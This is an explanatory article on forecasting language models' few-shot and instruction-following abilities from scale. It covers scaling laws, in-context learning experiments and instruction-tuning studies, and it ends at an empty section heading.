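# Can Few-Shot Learning and Instruction Following Be Predicted from a Language Model's Scale?

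## What does it mean to predict a language model's abilities from its scale?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. By repeatedly picking a piece and adding it to the passage, it can produce an answer, a translation or a computer program. Developers have to decide how large a model to build, and how much text to train it on, before they know what it will be able to do. Large training runs are so expensive that a developer can usually afford each one only once. Predicting a model's abilities from its scale means using existing smaller models to work out how well a larger one will do before anyone trains it.

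### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which made 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. In training, the model predicts each next token in real text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained this way on about 300 billion tokens. This phase is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training.

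Kaplan and colleagues also gave a simple way to estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training requires. To predict a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working back through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. "Scale" covers the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the compute.

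The measure of success in pretraining is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", then gives "like" 0.40 and "chocolate" 0.25. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.92 and 1.39. Their average, 1.54, is the loss on the sentence (many papers call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity). A lower loss is better, and a loss of 1.54 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. A loss of zero would require certainty about every next word, which is impossible for real text because people who write "I really like" continue in many different ways.

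For forecasting, developers measure a model's loss on text kept out of training. This loss depends partly on how a developer splits text into tokens, so two companies' figures are hard to compare. It measures next-token prediction, as Raschka points out, rather than success at any task a user cares about.

### One task in three forms

A base model only continues text, so a user has to write a prompt whose correct continuation is the answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, defined the usual terms for this. Here is one task, translating "The dog runs" into French, as a zero-shot prompt, a few-shot prompt and instruction-tuning data.

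| Form | The text | The model's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Translate English to French. The dog runs. → | stay as they are |
| Few-shot prompt | Translate English to French. The cat sleeps. → Le chat dort. The bird sings. → L'oiseau chante. The dog runs. → | stay as they are |
| Instruction tuning | A training example: "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'", paired with the answer "Le chien court." | change, over many such examples from many tasks |

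Brown and colleagues typically put between 10 and 100 worked examples into a few-shot prompt, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once. Few-shot learning is also called in-context learning. The word "learning" is used loosely, because Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in pretraining. The older alternative, fine-tuning, changes the model's parameters using thousands of labelled examples of a single task, so each new task needs its own dataset.

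Instruction tuning also changes the parameters, but its purpose is to make the model follow instructions in general. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets and trained a base model of 137 billion parameters on the mixture. To find out whether the model would then follow new instructions, they tested it only on kinds of task left out of the tuning. For translation, for example, they used a version of the model tuned on no translation data.

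Few-shot scores can be measured on a base model straight after pretraining. How well a model follows instructions depends on both pretraining and what the developer does afterwards, so a forecast based only on parameter count and pretraining tokens does not account for the developer's later work.

### The form of a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates loss or accuracy to scale. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the laws that made the idea standard for language models. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss follows a power law. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, as long as neither data nor compute is the limiting factor. Using ten times the compute, allocated optimally, multiplies it by about 0.89. These improvements are small but very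 regular. The network's shape mattered much less than its scale. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. This is a large part of why people forecast from scale rather than from the details of a design.

Their formulas had no lower limit, although they noted that the loss must flatten out somewhere above zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the limit in:

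$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term with N is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the term with D is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28 from more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters.

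With its constants filled in, the formula can help developers choose a model's size and the amount of training data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.99, of which 0.25 comes from limited data and only 0.05 from limited size, so Gopher was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. They attributed the difference to Kaplan's training schedule, which had made short runs look worse than they needed to, and to the small size of most of Kaplan's models.

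They then tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly as much compute as Gopher. The formula gives the model a loss of about 1.94. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but beat it on nearly every task they tried.

The general pattern in a scaling law is better supported than its exact coefficients. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* used three methods to estimate how fast the best model size grows with compute. Two gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49. The third, a fitted formula, gave 0.46, with an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 that is suspiciously narrow given the other two results. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partially reconstructed the data and challenged the reported confidence intervals. A scaling law also describes only one way of building models, over the range of sizes tested.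 Researchers usually fit these laws while holding the architecture and training data constant, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that both the form and the coefficients may change when those do.

### Loss, average score, named task

Predicting a model's "performance" can mean predicting its loss, its average score over many tasks, or its score on one named task. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.06 lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%, but Chinchilla did worse in four subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. A prediction that Chinchilla would do better than Gopher would therefore have been right about loss and average score but wrong about formal logic.

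Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, turned this contrast into a general claim. Loss falls regularly with scale, they argued, and the average over many tasks tends to improve along with it, while specific abilities can take everyone by surprise. They compared the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to one day's weather. Their best-known example is the addition of three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. (There was no version between 13 and 175 billion, so nobody could see what the curve did in the gap, and whether abilities really appear suddenly is a dispute of its own.)

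They added that people can use a language model for almost anything, so some abilities stay unknown until somebody thinks to ask for them. No formula can fix this, because a forecast covers only the tasks on its list. An average likewise covers only the tasks in it. Brown and colleagues plotted GPT-3's mean accuracy over 42 benchmarks against model size and got a steadily rising curve, but they warned readers not to treat it as a rigorous benchmark.

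Ganguli and colleagues saw a policy problem in the fact that loss changes regularly with scale while specific abilities do not. The regular loss makes it safer to invest in a bigger model, which will almost certainly be better in some way, but it is hard to prepare for abilities that can't be predicted.

The part of their claim about named tasks now looks too pessimistic, at least for short extrapolations. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted accuracy directly to training compute on twelve benchmarks, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Their predictions were off by two percentage points on average, with errors ranging from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on grade-school mathematics. But they fitted their curves only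 to models that scored at least five points above random guessing, so the method can't make predictions for a task on which every small model is still guessing.

Loss remains the preferred measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common measure for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards, and published the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). That seems fair as a description of the general state of knowledge, although OpenAI did forecast performance on one programming test in 2023.

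### What makes a forecast testable

A testable forecast of a language model's abilities must be made before the model is trained. It must name a quantity and the range it should fall in, and that same quantity must be measured after training. "Larger models will be better" is not testable, because almost any result is compatible with it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that come close to predicting abilities from scale. One was of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was close to the prediction.

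The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Here the smaller models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for four of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

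That claim is specific and dated, and it includes a visible miss, which is more than most forecasts in this field offer. But OpenAI didn't say in its report how far from the predicted curve GPT-4 could have landed before the method counted as a failure. It also published the predictions together with the results, so outsiders have to trust that the predictions were registered beforehand. And the method works only for problems that small models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

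In 2021, 73 forecasters publicly predicted the best MMLU score any model would reach by given dates, rather than at given scales. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Both proved too low by March 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored 67.6%, more than ten percentage points above the forecast for that June.

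## Do larger models learn more from examples in the prompt?

Putting a few worked examples into a prompt takes much less computation than further training, so it would be useful to predict how much they will improve a larger model's scores. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than its zero-shot accuracy, and took this as a sign that larger models are better at learning from a prompt. Later experiments partly support this interpretation, but also suggest that examples often just show a model which familiar task to do.

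### GPT-3 at eight sizes

Brown and colleagues trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on the same amount of text, so the differences between their scores come mainly from size and the compute that goes with it. They tested each model with no examples, with one, and with many, drawing the examples at random from the task's training set. On multiple-choice questions, they usually compared the probabilities the model gave each possible answer.

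On the average over their 42 benchmarks, the gap between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy widened as the models grew. The same pattern appears in their scores on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks:

| Parameters | No examples | One example | 32 examples | Gain from 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 | 9.6 |
| 350 million | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 8.8 |
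| 760 million | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 10.4 |
| 2.7 billion | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 14.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 | 11.3 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 12.5 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 15.0 |

The gain from examples in the prompt grows with model size, but unevenly. The model with 2.7 billion parameters gained more from examples than the one with 13 billion, and the smallest model did better with one example than with 32.

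Part of the gain also has little to do with learning. In WiC, one of the eight tasks, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would get half of these questions right, but every model scored zero without examples, which suggests that something was wrong with the form of the question or answer. With examples, the largest model scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, and rewording the question several times didn't help. Going from zero to 49.4% on one of eight tasks raises the average by about six points, which is a good part of the largest model's 15-point gain.

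The effect of examples varied a lot between tasks. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, they raised the largest model's score from 14.4% to 41.5%. On the harder half of a set of school science questions, they raised it only from 51.4% to 51.5%. LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, is the clearest case where model size determined whether examples helped at all. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised the largest model's accuracy by ten points, to 86.4%, and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 points.

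Accuracy on arithmetic did not rise smoothly with size. With 50 examples in the prompt, the model with 6.7 billion parameters got 11.9% of two-digit additions right, the one with 13 billion got 55.5%, and the one with 175 billion got all of them. The largest model got 76.9% with no examples, so size mattered more than examples on this task. Memorisation can't explain much of this success, because when Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their tests, they found only 17. Models of every size failed at some other tasks. Even with 100 examples, the largest model restored words spelled backwards less than 1% of the time.

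### Learning a task or recognising one

Brown and colleagues thought that whether GPT-3 learns from its prompt might vary by task. It must have learned to translate in pretraining, so examples of translation can only have shown it which task to do. Real learning is more likely in a puzzle they invented, in which the model removes random symbols from a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The largest model solved 8% of these puzzles from a description alone, 45% with one example and 67% with 100. Such puzzles were probably not in the training text, although the researchers couldn't rule it out.

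Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether models use the pairing of questions and answers in a prompt. They kept the questions but replaced every answer with one drawn at random. In a prompt with 16 film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", for example, a glowing review might be labelled "negative". A model that learned the task from these pairs should do badly. They tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, with two methods of getting an answer from each, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Scores fell by zero to five points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

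The examples still helped, because they showed the models which answers were allowed, what kind of text to expect and how the two were laid out. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Using more than eight examples added little, which makes sense if the examples mainly show a format.

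The result with random labels is weaker evidence against learning than it first appears. With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so random labels remove the evidence for the correct rule but don't support a wrong one. A model that has already learned what "positive" means can classify without using them. Making every label wrong is a harder test. Min and colleagues tried this on smaller models, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% on classification but still did better than with no examples.

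In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested several families of models by swapping the two labels in the examples but leaving the correct answers to the test questions unchanged. A model that ignored the examples would keep its usual score, and one that followed them perfectly would get nearly everything wrong. Small models' accuracy barely changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have been following the swapped labels. Google's PaLM base models fell to as low as 31%. PaLM is better for comparing model sizes because its three sizes share the same training data and method, while the size of text-davinci-002 is not public.

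A second experiment used "foo" and "bar" as labels. Nothing in ordinary text connects "foo" with a bad review, so the model has to learn the connection from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but well above chance with 540 billion. Adding examples also helped the larger models more.

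Size only partly explains how models respond to the labels in a prompt. With fully swapped labels, GPT-3's accuracy fell to chance but never below it, even at 175 billion parameters, so Jerry Wei and colleagues classed all its versions as "small". Instruction-tuned versions of PaLM got better at using "foo" and "bar" as labels but stopped following swapped labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that the open models LLaMA and Falcon usually do significantly worse with swapped labels on tasks where they normally beat guessing, so labels can affect a model even when it doesn't fully follow them.

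Examples therefore seem to help a model in two ways. They show it which familiar task to do, which works at most sizes and takes few examples. They can also teach it a new rule, which larger models learn better, especially when the rule conflicts with what they learned in training. GPT-3's widening gain on SuperGLUE could come from either effect or both, but better recognition of familiar tasks probably explains much of it, since even the largest GPT-3 never followed swapped labels.

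### Induction heads

A model's parameters stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so something already in the network must allow it to use the examples. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens while the network processes the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again:

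1. When the network processed "Dursley" the first time, a head in an earlier layer attached the information that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer looks for a token that came after "Mrs" before, and finds "Dursley".
3. This later head, called the induction head, raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence new to the model, but it can also lead to wrong predictions. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models that had formed these heads were better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

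Classifying a new film review requires more than copying names. Olsson and colleagues proposed that the same heads also find earlier passages that only resemble the current one and make a similar continuation more likely. In a prompt with labelled reviews, such a head could find a similar review and raise the probability of its label.

They had good evidence for small networks. Induction heads formed abruptly early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply in the same period. Networks with a single layer, which can't pass information from one head to the next in this way, didn't show this improvement, but they did when the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough to form induction heads. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only networks eliminated almost all of the ability. For their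 larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, their only evidence was that the two changes happened at the same time, and they acknowledged that other mechanisms might form in the same period.

Olsson and colleagues measured the ability by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. After the early change, the loss was about 0.4 lower at the later position, so the model gave the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability. The difference in loss was nearly the same for a tiny two-layer network and for the model with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted better at every position, but most of their advantage arose within the first ten tokens.

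By this measure, larger models don't gain more from a longer text than smaller ones do. This is consistent with the GPT-3 results, which measured accuracy on chosen tasks rather than average loss on ordinary text. As Olsson and colleagues pointed out, larger models also start from a lower loss, so reducing it by another 0.4 is probably harder for them. Anyone who forecasts few-shot accuracy from this measure alone would wrongly expect models of every size to benefit equally.

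### What the training data must look like

Pretraining teaches a model to use earlier text only if that text helps predict what comes next. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the properties of training data that lead a model to learn from its context. They trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled images, followed by a ninth that the model had to label. A model could succeed by memorising each character's label during training or, if the character had already appeared in the sequence, by looking up its label there. To test the second ability, they used characters the model had never seen and randomly gave them the labels 0 and 1.

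The models learned to look labels up in the sequence only when the data had two properties. Characters had to come in bursts, so that the one at the end of a sequence had often appeared earlier in it, and there had to be many different characters, each rare. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 made the models better at using the sequence and worse at memorising. Giving a character different labels in different sequences also helped the models learn to use the sequence. Ordinary language has all three properties. A surname may occur ten times in one news article and hardly ever elsewhere, and the meaning of "bank" depends on the text around it.

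When every character was equally common, the models could not keep both the ability to memorise characters and the ability to use the sequence for new ones. A single model could memorise the common characters and still use the sequence for new ones when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with roughly the same imbalance as words in many languages. Recurrent networks, an older design, never learned to use the sequence, even with the same data and number of parameters.

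The ability to learn from the prompt can also fade during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on artificial data that they could predict using either the context or memorised answers. The models first used the context, then switched to memorised answers, while their training loss kept falling. This happened at a range of model sizes. It could matter for developers who train a compact model for unusually long to make it cheap to run, since they couldn't detect the change from the loss. In the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied, however, the benefit of earlier text stayed constant for the rest of training. This may be because real text keeps introducing new names and facts that a model can't have memorised.

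Parameter and token counts are therefore not enough to forecast few-shot performance. A developer could change that performance by changing the mix of training data while keeping both counts the same.

### Formulas for the number of examples

A user who has tried five examples may want to know what 50 would do. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared four formulas for this. The simplest is a power law in the number of examples, which levels off as the prompt gets longer. They derived another from the assumption that the model already knows several tasks and uses the examples to work out which one it is facing. With one right task and one wrong one, the formula is:

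$$p(n)=\frac{\rho^{+}(P^{+})^{Kn+1}+\rho^{-}(P^{-})^{Kn+1}}{\rho^{+}(P^{+})^{Kn}+\rho^{-}(P^{-})^{Kn}}$$

Here p(n) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer after n examples. Before any examples, the model gives the right task a weight of ρ⁺ and the wrong one a weight of ρ⁻. P⁺ is the probability it would give to the correct answer if all the weight were on the right task, and P⁻ is that probability if all the weight were on the wrong task. K is how much evidence the model takes from each example.

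Suppose that P⁺ is 0.8, P⁻ is 0.2 and K is 1. Each example then makes the right task four times as likely relative to the wrong one. These invented values give the following curves for a model that starts out thinking the right task unlikely and for one that starts out undecided:

| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight of 5% on the right task | 23% | 30% | 47% | 66% | 76% | 79% |
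| Starting weight of 50% on the right task | 50% | 68% | 76% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

Both curves level off at 80%, because in this formula examples only help the model identify a task it has already learned. After five examples the two models score almost the same, although the examples raised one model's score much more. A score at a single prompt length therefore can't show whether a larger model is better at the task itself or just identifies it from fewer examples.

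Arora and colleagues tested the formulas on transformers with up to 114 million parameters, which they trained on artificial sequences. All four formulas fitted whole curves about equally well, with typical errors just under 3% of the average value. When the researchers fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the error was about 5% for the formula above, 6% for the power law, and 8% and 11% for the other two. The formulas can therefore help extend a curve to more examples, but this result doesn't predict the curve of a larger model that nobody has trained.

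Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, put training compute and prompt length into one formula:

$$\text{score}=\left[1-e^{-A(C/C_0)^{\alpha}}\right]\times\left[1-e^{-B(n/n_0)^{\beta}}\right]$$

C is the training compute, n is the length of the prompt in tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted separately for each kind of task. (A further factor brings the score down to almost zero when the prompt is longer than the model can handle.) The first bracket is the best score a model can reach with any number of examples. The second is the share of that score it reaches with a prompt of n tokens.

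For arithmetic, they estimated A = 9.96, C₀ = 9.7 × 10²⁹ and α = 0.26. This gives a best possible score of about 13% for Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 16% for the version with 13 billion and 23% for the one with 70 billion. If a short prompt gets a model to half of its best score and a long one gets it to 90%, the predictions are:

| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt | Gain |
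|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.6% | 11.9% | 5.3 points |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.2 points |
| Llama-2-70B | 11.6% | 20.8% | 9.2 points |

The gain grows with compute, as it did for GPT-3, but only because the formula multiplies the two brackets. Montgomery and colleagues chose to multiply them because they expected more context to help only as far as a model can use it. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) instead derives the loss of a simplified network as a sum, with separate terms for network size and context length, so a longer context lowers the loss by the same amount at every size.

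The formula fitted its own data closely, with average errors of 1.0 points on arithmetic, 3.7 on common-sense questions and 0.7 on translation. But the data came from 12 variants of two models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, whose training compute differs by a factor of two, and almost any rising curve can fit two levels of compute. Predictions for other models are a better test. For Llama-2-70B, which took about five times as much compute as the 13B model, the predictions were off by 0.2 points on arithmetic, 3.1 on common sense and 2.5 on translation. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the common-sense prediction was 26 points too low. The formula seems to work better within a family of models than between families, as one would expect if training data matters as much as Chan and colleagues found.

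### Reasoning models

None of these experiments used a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out its working at length before it answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that few-shot prompts made its reasoning model R1 do worse. The results of Min and colleagues suggest why examples might at least have stopped helping. If examples mainly show the format and the permitted answers, a model that follows instructions well can get both from a one-sentence description. That doesn't explain why examples would do harm, but the model may be imitating them when its own approach would have worked better.

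This finding comes from one developer's report about one model, so it may not hold for reasoning models in general. Still, it is reason to suspect that post-training can shrink the benefit of examples or even reverse it, which makes few-shot curves from base models a risky guide to a finished product. A developer can easily check this by running the same test questions with and without examples after post-training.

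## Do larger models follow instructions better?

Most people who use a language model describe what they want without giving examples. Larger models generally handle such requests better, but how a developer tunes a model can matter more than its size. Instruction tuning can help a model with only 3 billion parameters. The first large experiment had suggested that it helps only very large models, but other researchers made it work at that smaller size within a month.

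### FLAN's apparent threshold

Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into 12 groups by task type and tested their tuned model, FLAN, only on groups left out of its tuning. The 137-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples.

Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes on about 40 tasks, then tested them on three groups of tasks left out of the tuning: common-sense reasoning, factual questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Tuning substantially improved the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on these new tasks, but it made those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters worse. The researchers suggested that learning 40 tasks might take up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model would have some left for learning to follow instructions in general.

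The gains depended on the instructions. When the researchers tuned the model on the same questions and answers without any instructions, it did much worse on new tasks. Instructions helped less when the task was to finish a sentence or paragraph, which a base model already does. On seven common-sense and pronoun tasks, many of them in this form, tuning improved the scores on only three.

A forecaster with only these results would have predicted that instruction tuning starts to help somewhere between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters.

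### How the threshold moved

A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reported that much the same method improved models with 11 billion and 3 billion parameters. The larger model, T0, had a sixteenth as many parameters as GPT-3 but matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets, all from types of task that T0 had not been tuned on.

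Sanh and colleagues pointed to two differences from FLAN that might explain the result. They had started from T5, a Google model that learned to fill in missing stretches of text before it learned to continue text. Their prompts were also more varied, because 36 contributors had written them in whatever style they liked. In one, the user is a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 test datasets, whereas extra prompts had made almost no difference to FLAN. The researchers didn't test which difference mattered more.

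Chung and colleagues (2022) at Google then tuned T5 on far more tasks. According to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), they used 1,836 tasks, and the resulting Flan-T5 models have 80 million to 11 billion parameters. They also used the same data to tune Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, producing Flan-PaLM.

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) examined which parts of this method mattered. They tuned all five sizes of T5 on random selections of tasks, from eight up to the full set, and tested them on MMLU, which was not in the tuning data. Scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled. Only the model with 80 million parameters reached its best score before the full set. The model with 250 million parameters was still improving at about 1,800 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 40 tasks use up the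 capacity of a model with 8 billion.

They also tuned the T5 model with 3 billion parameters on several collections of tasks and compared its MMLU scores:

| Tuning data | No examples in the prompt | A few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6% | 31.1% |
| FLAN's tasks | 41.4% | 34.8% |
| The full prompt collection behind T0 | 46.1% | 34.1% |
| Flan-T5's tasks | 50.3% | 52.4% |

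Among models of the same size, the choice of tuning data changed the score by almost 15 points without examples and 21 points with them. The best version also beat OPT-IML-Max, a tuned model with 175 billion parameters, which scored 49.1% and 47.1%. The Flan-T5 data included reversed tasks, in which the model might get an answer and have to write the question. Leaving these out lowered the score without examples by 8.6 points.

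The threshold that Wei and colleagues found therefore depended on their training recipe. A forecast based on their five models might have worked for a sixth model tuned in the same way, but it would have been wrong about what small models can learn. When tuning fails on every small model, a forecaster can't tell from that alone whether the models are too small or the recipe is poor.

### More tasks or more parameters

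Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) measured in *Super-NaturalInstructions* how the gains from instruction tuning grow with model size and the number of training tasks. With 88 contributors, they collected 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition and a few worked examples. They tuned T5 on 757 of these tasks to produce Tk-Instruct, then tested it on 119 English tasks of kinds not used in training. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

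| Method | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from an example in the prompt | none | 28.5 |
| T5 without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained directly on the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct's score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of both the number of tasks and the number of parameters. A version with about 780 million parameters scored 48.0 after tuning on 757 tasks, and one with 3 billion scored 48.4 after tuning on 128. About six times as many tasks therefore made up for having a quarter of the parameters. The smaller model also scored far above the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5, so here too tuning helped a model well below FLAN's threshold.

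Adding more examples of the same task helped much less. Scores stopped improving at 64 examples per task, although the datasets contained about 3,000 per task on average.

These scores measure more than instruction following, because the prompts contained two worked examples as well as the definition. When Wang and colleagues tuned and tested the 3-billion-parameter model on definitions alone, it scored 45.0. It scored higher with two examples and no definition (49.3), and highest with both (54.3).

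### What users ask for

Academic datasets contain many classification tasks and questions with short answers, but customers mostly ask for something else. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, classified the prompts that users had sent to OpenAI's models. About 46% asked for a new piece of text, such as a story, and only 3.5% asked for a classification. The researchers tuned GPT-3 for such requests in three steps:

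1. Hired contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked the answers that models gave to about 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second model rated highly.

The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters won 85% of comparisons with the untuned model of the same size, and 71% when the untuned model had a few-shot prompt. People who had produced none of the training data had about the same preferences. Since InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3, the success of tuning at small sizes can't be due only to T5's unusual pretraining.

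Ouyang and colleagues also tuned one version of GPT-3 on FLAN's tasks and another on T0's. They compared both versions and InstructGPT with a model that had gone through only the first of InstructGPT's three training steps. The FLAN version won 29.8% of its comparisons, the T0 version 26.8%, and InstructGPT 73.4%. But on the tasks of Wang and colleagues, InstructGPT scored ten points lower than Tk-Instruct, which had a sixteenth as many parameters. Each model did best on requests like those it was trained on, so a forecast has to specify the kind of instruction as well as the size of the model.

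For some instructions, tuning didn't replace size. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. GPT-3 succeeded 1.1% of the time with 1.3 billion parameters, 8.7% with 6.7 billion and 38.5% with 175 billion. At the same sizes, InstructGPT succeeded 2.5%, 5.4% and 35.6% of the time. Contractors had preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of the full GPT-3, but it almost never completed this task.

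### Exact constraints

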